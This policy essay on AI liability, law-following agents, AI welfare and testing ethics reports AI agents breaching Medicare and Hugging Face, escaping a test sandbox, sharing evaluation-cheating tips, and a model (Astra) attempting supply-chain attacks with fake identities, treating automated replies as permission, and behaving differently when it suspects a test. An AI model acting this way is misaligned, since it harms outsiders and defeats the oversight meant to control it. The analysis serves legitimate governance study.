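On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, and the agency's staff didn't notice the email until the following afternoon. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

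Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused intended or knew, and it is not clear that anyone here intended a break-in. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, called agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so it can't legally hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intent or knowledge, and Hattie thought this would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

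Australia's federal criminal code may offer a way around this, because a court can attribute fault to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. OpenAI was running the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, which might be evidence of such a culture, although a company can tolerate carelessness without tolerating break-ins.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, wants Australia to prosecute OpenAI. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University, objected to OpenAI calling the agent "misaligned", since developers program these models to overcome obstacles. If she is right,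 OpenAI could have foreseen a break-in without wanting one, which would make negligence easier to show than intent.

To win a negligence claim, the government would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, didn't take reasonable precautions and thereby caused damage. The missing safeguards and the almost two months OpenAI took to notice the breach would help its case. Damage would be harder to prove. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident "relatively minor", and the main loss was probably the time staff spent investigating and repairing the portal. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. A careless developer could therefore escape liability because the breach happened to do little harm.

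Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes whether or not it was careless. This helps victims who can't find out what went wrong inside a lab, and it puts the cost on the company that chose to run the risk. The main objection is that developers who took every reasonable precaution must also pay, which is harder for a small company than a large one. Australia has no general rule of strict liability for dangerous activities, because its High Court absorbed the old rule into negligence in 1994. Such a rule wouldn't have helped much with Medicare anyway, since the government would still have needed to show a loss.

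Strict liability may also improve safety less than its supporters hope. AI companies insure themselves against claims, so liability changes their behavior only if insurers can price the risk or help reduce it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* the sceptics' point that insurance does not seem to have improved security practices in cybersecurity, arguably a similar field.

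The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

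Even so, the directive wouldn't have helped a European agency in Medicare's position. OpenAI was using the agent internally and hadn't put it on the market. The directive also compensates only individuals, and it covers personal data files that are destroyed or corrupted, but not the harm of someone else reading them. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims remain under each country's own law.

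Australia may deal with the problem of intent more directly. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the breach. One was to consider criminal law reforms, and the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it develops. A prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the plans also include mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, and that legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

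An evaluation body could establish what a developer should have foreseen, which precautions careful developers take and whether this one took them, but it shouldn't decide whether OpenAI committed a crime or owes anyone money. A court applying the proposed offence would need the body's findings, as would anyone applying the principles for AI that King Charles launched in December, which The National quotes as giving developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The Cambridge workshop discussed a proposed test that suits a technical body especially well. Under this test, an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of thing.

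### Whose law should an agent obey?

The Medicare agent apparently used unlawful means to complete a lawful task. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. It calls an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman".

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about AI agents in government. A human official who receives an unlawful order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent built only to obey has neither. Lawsuits are also a weak remedy, because immunity rules often protect the state and its staff. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agents in high-stakes settings such as government to follow the law, starting with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They doubt that agents should have to obey every law, and they consider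 preventing murder much more important than preventing jaywalking.

AI agents currently can't break the law, because the law imposes duties on persons and agents aren't persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) says that telling an agent to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to do so. He and his colleagues propose making agents "legal actors", which would have duties without the rights of a person.

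Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, found close parallels to this arrangement in Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts. Neither is a legal person, yet both hold separate assets, face lawsuits and penalties, and need official approval before they can operate. A regulator could similarly approve an agent before its release, take fines from money set aside for the purpose, and suspend the agent if it kept trying to break the law.

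The argument for holding AGI to the law rather than to morality is that democratic legislatures enact laws, the law has recognised written sources, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Moral principles chosen by a company's staff have none of these advantages. If this argument succeeds, it also weakens the case for putting ethicists on the body, since lawyers could check an agent against statutes without taking a view on what is right.

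Hernandez Delgado gives a good reason to doubt that it succeeds. An agent trained to obey the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one that obeys the spirit has to work out what a rule is for, which requires the moral and social judgment that the proposal was meant to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that the agent could predict how a court would rule, as long as it doesn't count on bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. This works less well for rules that seldom reach a court, including many that bind a government's executive branch.

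Choosing which country's law to apply is harder still. The Medicare breach is an easy case because the United States and Australia both prohibit hacking. But suppose a government makes it a crime not to report dissidents. An agent that follows local law would have to inform on its user, while one that follows only American law would impose that law on everybody else. A short list of prohibitions that nearly all countries share would avoid most of these conflicts, but it would leave out a great deal of law.

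Even a good law may work badly when software obeys it perfectly. Participants in the Cambridge workshop pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and that automatic compliance could apply rules more strictly than legislators intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that an action that is harmless when one person does it may be damaging when agents do it at superhuman speed or scale. The paper also notes that legal concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to software. Most workshop participants favored some version of inferring an agent's intent from whatever best explains its behavior, although many doubted that agents have mental states.

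Some participants also worried that legal duties for agents would draw attention away from their developers. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI would surely prefer a fine on the agent to a prosecution of the company. Duties for agents are therefore safer if they add to the developer's liability rather than replace it, which is how O'Keefe and colleagues present them.

The most serious objection for an evaluation body is technical. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during testing and stops once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behavior. A legislature could require law-following agents now, but no one would know how to confirm that a developer had built one.

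That doesn't justify waiting for a solution, which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls reckless. The paper also calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt. An evaluation body could measure how often an agent breaks a given set of laws, including when it has reason to think nobody is watching, and keep checking after release. Legislatures would have to choose the laws, and courts would have to interpret them.

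### Could the system itself have a claim?

Imposing duties on agents raises the question of whether people might have duties to them. Some workshop participants thought an agent would need procedural rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal, for a finding against it to be fair. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that this seems correct.

Two kinds of standing are at issue. A being has *moral status* if its interests count for its own sake, and *legal personhood* if the law treats it as a holder of rights and duties. The law treats companies as persons although nobody thinks they can suffer, but it doesn't treat dogs, which can suffer, as persons.

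*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, makes the best-known case for considering the moral status of AI. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. Roughly, a robustly agentic system sets and pursues goals through something like beliefs, desires and reflection. The paper treats either property as a possible basis for moral status but doesn't claim that any existing system has that status. It asks companies to acknowledge the issue, begin assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

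Anthropic has done the most in response. It hired one of the paper's co-authors, Kyle Fish, to work on AI welfare, and in 2025 it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Later that year it promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models after retiring them. Much of the appeal of these measures is that they cost little, so the company can think them worthwhile without believing that Claude has feelings.

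Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this approach is a mistake. In a 2025 essay he argued that there is no evidence of consciousness in today's systems and that developers should avoid building ones that *seem* conscious, because people will come to believe the systems are conscious and campaign for their rights. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that intelligence brings consciousness and thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

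Tests offer little help in deciding between these views. Language models learn from human writing about feelings, so a model that describes pain convincingly may only have learned how people describe pain. Finding that a system is AGI wouldn't settle the question either. Current definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, and a system could match a well-educated adult on every ability without having any experiences, or have experiences long before its abilities matched anyone's.

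Lawmakers have been much readier to take a position, at least on personhood. Idaho passed a law against granting it to AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots in 2017, but decided in 2020 that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 also rejects AI personhood, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration's signatories include Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair. It calls for people to have the power to shut powerful systems down immediately, which would be hard to reconcile with giving those systems a right to continue.

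These laws may not stay as simple as they look. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a New York court that refused legal personhood to a chimpanzee in 2014 because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. If legislatures gave AI agents duties, that reason for denying them personhood would no longer apply. More fundamentally, denying an AI system rights by statute doesn't settle whether it can suffer.

An evaluation body would be wise not to vote on whether a model is conscious, because the evidence is too weak and a confident error could do harm. People might mistreat a conscious model, or hesitate to shut down a dangerous one because they wrongly believe it is conscious. The body could still ask whether a developer has looked into the question and taken inexpensive precautions. It could also set out what evidence would change its mind, which would require some people who know the philosophy of mind.

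### People who never agreed to be part of a test

The Medicare agent was one of several such cases. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents also took over an outside wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Agents from its competitor Anthropic have also broken into other organisations' websites.

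These organisations bore the risks of experiments they didn't know about. The experiments had a serious purpose, since a developer that doesn't know how well its model can hack may unknowingly release a hacking tool to criminals. But a good purpose doesn't entitle a researcher to break into someone else's property, even if the break-in does little damage. The owner of a small website may also be far less likely to notice a break-in than Hugging Face was. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without his company's email.

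Fifteen US state attorneys general demand that OpenAI stop evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it shows that it can run them responsibly. In their letter of 3 August, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they say that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They also point out that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible for the intrusion until Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to the FBI.

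This is a reasonable condition, but a ban on testing could leave the public worse off if OpenAI kept releasing models without measuring how well they hack. Halting these tests protects people only if the company also holds back untested models.

Walsh suggested the simpler remedy of disconnecting the computer from the internet. That suits a hacking test with simulated targets, provided the isolation works. It suits the Medicare agent less well, because an agent that does research presumably needs the web. Someone would have to watch such an agent as it worked and be able to stop it. Kwon said at the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is sound advice, since criminals will have capable agents too, but it leaves outsiders to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

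An evaluation can wrong an outsider even without a break-in. Much of the world's software depends on volunteer maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into a project. Suppose an agent under evaluation pestered or threatened a real maintainer until he accepted its code. The agent might never access his computer, and hacking laws might not apply, but the testers would still have experimented on him without his consent.

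Companies also have wide discretion over whether to tell the people affected. In testimony reported by LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notifying the Australian authorities was up to them. Both said they would support a legal duty to report. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to "inform even with partial information".

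OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Looking for breaches as they happen would presumably cost less, and the people affected would have found out months earlier.

An evaluation body could be more useful here than on any of the other questions. Before a dangerous test begins, it could require proof that the test environment is isolated and that a person with the authority to stop the test will be on duty. It could set a deadline for telling anyone whose systems an agent has reached. It could also ask developers to promise in advance to pay for repairs, so that a victim wouldn't need to prove negligence, and it could refuse a test whose likely findings didn't justify the risk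 to outsiders. These decisions require knowledge of how the tests work, which courts and legislatures mostly lack.

### Who benefits, and who agreed?

Almost no one has a say in the decision to build AGI. Consent in the medical sense, where each person exposed to a risk agrees to it, can't be the standard, because no company can ask eight billion people for permission. If each of them had a veto, nobody could build a power station or an airport either.

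The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People accept some danger from other people's cars, for example, partly because they can use the roads themselves. If Hansson is right, whether anyone may impose the risks of AGI depends partly on who gets its benefits. A developer that kept nearly all the gains while everyone shared the danger would fail his test, even if the danger was fairly small.

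Little in current law prevents such an outcome apart from ordinary tax and competition rules. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits, and anything above the cap would have gone to its nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, the lawyer behind law-following AI, and other researchers proposed that AI companies sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. A company gives up little by signing before it has such profits, but it may regret the promise once it does.

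Dividing income fairly wouldn't settle who holds power. O'Keefe and colleagues fear a society whose ultimate ruler is whoever controls the most AI henchmen. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also opposes concentrating power in technology companies, and calls for a halt to the race for superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support. This position takes consent seriously, but it doesn't specify how much support would count as strong or which public would have to give it.

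The principles that King Charles launched are milder, and some of the companies back them. According to IT-Online (2026), they call for the benefits and burdens of AI to be shared fairly and describe AI as an essential engine of human progress. They aren't meant to prescribe regulation, and they came out of confidential discussions. That may have made it easier for companies to agree, but a private meeting of AI leaders can't consent on the public's behalf.

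Supporters of rapid development can reply that nobody has consented to delay either. If AGI would speed up the discovery of treatments, a pause would harm patients who might otherwise have lived. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats waiting as harmless, but it doesn't show that a developer should choose between the two risks, since the developer stands to profit from one of them.

Kwon seemed to agree, at least about when a company must disclose a breach. According to LBC, he told the Australian inquiry that society's representatives should settle more of these matters instead of leaving them all to OpenAI. Elected legislatures are the obvious candidates, but each represents only its own citizens. American politicians can accept a risk on behalf of Americans but not Australians, and the Medicare breach showed that an American company's experiment can affect Australians without anyone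 in Canberra knowing. Australians are also more likely to see AI as a risk (44%) than as an opportunity (17%), according to an August survey by JWS Research.

Copyright gives a small preview of how such disputes may go. AI companies want to train models on Australian books and journalism, and the government has reportedly considered letting them use the material unless the owner objects. Kate Gilchrist of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation told the inquiry that this "places the burden on rights holders", who can't search the whole internet for sites on which to opt out. An opt-out rule treats silence as consent, and with AGI most people wouldn't have a way to opt out.

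Any body that sets thresholds has to face the separate problem of how much risk is tolerable. An evaluation body has no standing to consent to the risks of a release on anyone's behalf, but it could usefully estimate who would bear them and who would gain, and publish those estimates in terms that a legislature could act on.

### What to decide and what to hand over

Each of the five questions includes some facts that the body could establish and some choices that it shouldn't make, so they are hard to categorize. The table divides them by whether the body would have better evidence than a court or legislature and whether its answer would bind people who had no say in appointing it.

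| Question | The body can answer | The body can only frame | Courts and legislatures should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by autonomous systems | What was foreseeable and which precautions were missing | How to divide responsibility between developer and deployer | Guilt, damages, and the choice between negligence and strict liability |
| Obedience to law | How reliably an agent obeys a given set of laws | Conflicts between the letter and the purpose of a law | Which laws apply and what they mean |
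| Moral status and personhood | Whether the developer has assessed the issue and taken cheap precautions | Whether the system's interests count | Legal personhood and rights |
| Outsiders in testing | Whether and how a dangerous test may go ahead | What outsiders would reasonably accept | Penalties, compensation, and a duty to report |
| Power, income and consent | Who would probably gain and who would bear the risk | Whether that distribution is fair | Taxes, limits on power, and permission to impose the risk |

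Of these questions, testing on or near outsiders is the one the body can come closest to answering itself. It can only frame the question of moral status, because nobody has the evidence to settle it. Liability, the choice of laws and consent to risk are mainly for courts and legislatures to decide, using facts the body would supply.

Handing a question over doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer it soon. Australia's government moved quickly after the Medicare breach but doesn't expect to introduce its bill until 2027. Until a law passes, the developer decides by default, so a body that properly declines to decide should at least publish what it knows and identify who should act on it.

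## Why should ethicists and lawyers take part in a technical evaluation?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that deciding that a test has established something already involves a judgment about how much harm a mistake would do. They call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The argument gives an evaluation body good reason to have someone consider values during testing, not only after engineers have established the facts. It doesn't show that this person should be an ethicist or a lawyer, and the evidence on that point doesn't reflect well on either profession.

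### How sure is sure enough?

No experiment proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, it is reasonable to demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

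A tester can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. With any given test, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A better test can reduce both, but it costs money. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas puts the cost of a two-year cancer study of only 200 rats at roughly $3 million.

Rudner wrote about the judgment a scientist makes in accepting a hypothesis. Douglas found the same kind of judgment at a much earlier stage, in the recording of data. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. American regulators relied heavily on the study, so other pathologists re-read the same slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumor counts changed each time. The seven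 pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed so often that they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their re-reading.

A pathologist has to classify the growth on a borderline slide as harmless or malignant. Calling every doubtful growth harmless risks more cancer among the public, while calling every one malignant risks needless costs for industry. Hiding which rats received the chemical would normally help, but the livers of the high-dose rats were visibly damaged, so the pathologists could tell. Douglas concludes that they had to consider how their errors would affect people. In her view, values bear only on how much evidence to require and how to decide when the evidence is inconclusive, and wanting a result doesn't count as evidence for it.

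### The cut-off

Simple algebra makes the argument exact. Suppose a body must decide whether to impose a precaution against a danger that is real with probability p. Let C_f be the loss from a false alarm and C_m the loss from a missed danger. A correct decision counts as zero loss, so C_m is the harm the precaution would have prevented minus the loss the precaution itself would have caused.

Imposing the precaution is a mistake only if the danger isn't real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × C_m. The body should therefore act when

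p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

Adding p × C_f to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The table applies this to a danger with a probability of 30%, taking the cost of a false alarm as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | Don't act |
| 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.7 | Act |

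Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about what to do. At a probability of 30%, the decision changes once a miss is more than two and a third times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who says that 30% is "not enough to worry about" is assuming, probably without noticing, that a miss is not that much worse.

The rule also makes moral assumptions. It adds up losses as if it didn't matter who suffers them, although a false alarm mostly hurts the developer and its customers, while a miss may hurt people who never used the product. Anyone who agrees with Hansson that a risk has to be part of a fair system will object to ignoring this difference. The rule also assumes that the precaution works. If the precaution prevents only half the harm, the probability of harm must be twice as high to justify it.

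### Astra and the strangers' code

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software the target relies on. The agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer caught the code and refused it.

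AISI then built a simulation to see how often OpenAI's models would do the same. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model faces a hard hacking challenge, has a record of failed attempts, and seems to have internet access by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers, websites and maintainers, so no real person was at risk. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model itself would do.

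GPT-5.5 never carried out a supply chain attack in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the pre-release version of Astra in 29.2%. Nobody had asked for an attack, and Astra proposed the idea itself. In some runs, it also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews of its code.

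These rates are the measured part of a verdict on Astra, but they also depend on choices like those the pathologists made. Souly and colleagues counted a run if Astra attempted to deliver malicious code, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it. Astra sometimes justified an attack as harmless by design, and a grader who accepted this excuse would have reported a lower rate. Some runs ended with the model stuck at an earlier stage, such as a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate. The zero for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios.

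The biggest doubt is whether Astra behaved as it did because it suspected it was in a simulation. It often raised the possibility and was sometimes right about flaws in the set-up. But it also miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and concluded from this that the string was fake, and it attacked some targets it had earlier described as probably real.

The choice of scenarios matters even more than the grading. OpenAI came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two models. Its system card calls Astra better aligned than Sol and reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI sampled its own staff's ordinary work, while AISI constructed unusual and frustrating situations around a failure that had already happened once. Which result should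 count for more depends partly on how often such situations arise, which is a factual question. It also depends on how to weigh a rare but serious wrong to an outsider against better behavior on ordinary days, which data cannot settle.

The moral part of the verdict therefore includes how much risk to outsiders is acceptable, what would justify it, and how to judge Astra's habit of asking first. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most trouble in early testing, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that a human probably hadn't written it. The older models never asked. Asking is surely better than not asking, but a person who knows that nobody has read the question doesn't have permission.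 Some of the blame also belongs to whoever runs an agent with nobody there to answer its questions, which is standard practice in tests of this kind.

The first legal question is authorization. The simulation had no real victim, so it is hard to see what offence anyone could have committed, but the July incident involved real people. OpenAI says that AISI's prompt identified the networks that were in scope, named several systems that were out of scope, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. This left most of the internet on neither list. A lawyer would doubt that permission to download tools covers attacking the people who make them. She would also point out that Astra was asking the wrong person, since AISI couldn't have given that permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, consent has to come from someone entitled to control access to the computer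 in question.

The cut-off formula needs the probability that a stated danger is real, for example that Astra will attack at least one outsider this year if companies let it do security work unsupervised. It would be a mistake to use 29.2% for this, because that rate comes from scenarios built to provoke attacks, with the filters off, and may greatly overstate the risk in any one task. But the risk grows with the number of tasks. If each task carried a 1% chance of an attack, 100 independent tasks would carry a 63% chance of at least one.

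The cut-off also depends on the precaution. Keeping such an agent in an isolated network does little harm if the danger is not real. If failing to isolate a dangerous agent would do 99 times as much harm as isolating a safe one, the cut-off is 1%, which Astra very probably exceeds. Withholding the model from everybody would do far more harm if it proved unnecessary, so it requires a higher probability. The same test result can therefore justify isolating the agent without justifying a ban.

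### Why not just report the probability?

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, thought that Rudner had misdescribed the scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and neither accept nor reject them. The cut-off formula follows from his rule of choosing the action with the greater expected value, but he didn't think applying the formula was the scientist's job.

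His best example is a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose tests give a certain probability that the batch contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the injection. A scientist who "accepts" the batch as safe has to guess how it will be used, and a general scientific law has too many uses for anyone to guess them all. Similarly, a student running Astra on a spare laptop and a company running it next to a power station risk different harms, so one verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can't suit both.

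British officials came close to this division of labor in December. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. AISI also listed the conditions that made the task easier, such as the absence of human defenders. A different agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, then told organizations to revisit their risk assessments but warned them not to treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

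Rudner had anticipated the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still makes a value judgment. That doesn't seem to follow, because being 30% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a further claim about one's confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but tries to defend his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Advisers have to put their findings into a form policymakers can use, and she argues that this practical need forces them to make value judgments.

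Climate science is the usual test case for whether scientists can keep values out of their findings. The philosopher Gregor Betz has pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as evidence that they can. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even this panel has to translate its claims for its audience. Translation leaves room for judgment, because somebody has to decide how probable something must be to count as "likely".

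Douglas's answer is better for AI testing. By the time a minister receives a probability, the pathologist has already classified the doubtful slides, and the minister cannot reclassify them. Similarly, someone at AISI decided which scenarios to write and what counted as delivering malicious code. Souly and colleagues publish many of these choices, which helps, but few ministers will read the methods section.

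*Making Uncertainties Explicit* offers a sensible compromise, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. AI evaluation currently meets neither condition. The choice of scenarios greatly affects the result, as the dispute between AISI and OpenAI shows. The headline that Astra attacked "despite being told not to" is also accurate for only a handful of runs. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Astra defied a clear prohibition 29.2% of the time, but AISI tested the clearer wording separately and saw the full attack in 4 of 49 runs.

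Jeffrey is still right that testers shouldn't decide for everyone what risk is acceptable. But his division of labor doesn't remove value judgments from the testing, so it is worth having someone look for them before the test runs.

### Do ethicists know better?

Peter Singer made the classic case for moral expertise in *Moral Experts* (1972). Earlier philosophers, including C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer, had denied that their profession gave them any special authority on how people should live. Singer replied that moral problems are hard even for someone with good intentions, because they require gathering information, combining it with moral principles and avoiding errors of reasoning. Philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can work on such problems full time. He thought it would be surprising if none of this made them more likely to reach a sound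 conclusion.

In *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), David Archard argues that modern moral philosophers can't claim more moral expertise than everyone else, because they test their theories against common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. If a theory implies that torturing children is fine, philosophers discard the theory. His case is careful partly because he doesn't treat the easier objections as decisive. These are that philosophers disagree, that nobody can reliably identify the experts, that morality may not be objective, and that the public ignores philosophers' advice.

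The argument is good but not conclusive. Linguists test theories of grammar against the judgments of native speakers, yet they know things about the language that speakers don't. Archard allows that philosophers may have limited expertise of this kind, since they can develop a full set of moral judgments from common starting points. But he argues that they still shouldn't want others to defer to them, because autonomy requires people to make up their own minds and democracy requires citizens to settle public questions together. This second argument would apply to an AGI body even if Singer were entirely right about philosophers' abilities.

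Singer's claim is also partly empirical. If training improves moral judgment, philosophers should at least be harder to sway with irrelevant details. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They surveyed more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about 750 academics from other fields and about 1,400 people outside academia online. Participants judged pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. In one familiar pair, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, they can push one person into its path.

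The order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The philosophers then answered questions about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases substantially affected which principles they endorsed. This is more worrying than the effect on their judgments about the cases, because philosophers are supposed to apply their principles to new problems.

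Because people may answer online surveys carelessly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also added a framing problem based on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the original experiment, 72% of participants chose a program that would certainly save 200 people over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22% chose the same program when it was described as one in which 400 people would die.

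Several hundred philosophers took part in the 2015 study, and wording and order swayed them as much as they swayed other academics. The delay didn't help. Philosophers who said they already knew the problem, had a stable opinion about it or specialized in it did no better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), a later and broader study by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, tested five biases and found that expert ethicists were subject to some of them but had a small advantage over laypeople in some cases.

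These experiments measure quick verdicts on short puzzles, while an evaluation body would presumably want months of argument from its ethicists, so the results don't refute Singer. But they suggest that the body shouldn't ask an ethicist for a gut feeling about a test report. A philosopher may well react differently to "Astra attempted the attack in 29.2% of runs" than to "Astra didn't attempt the final step in 70.8% of runs", though both describe the same result.

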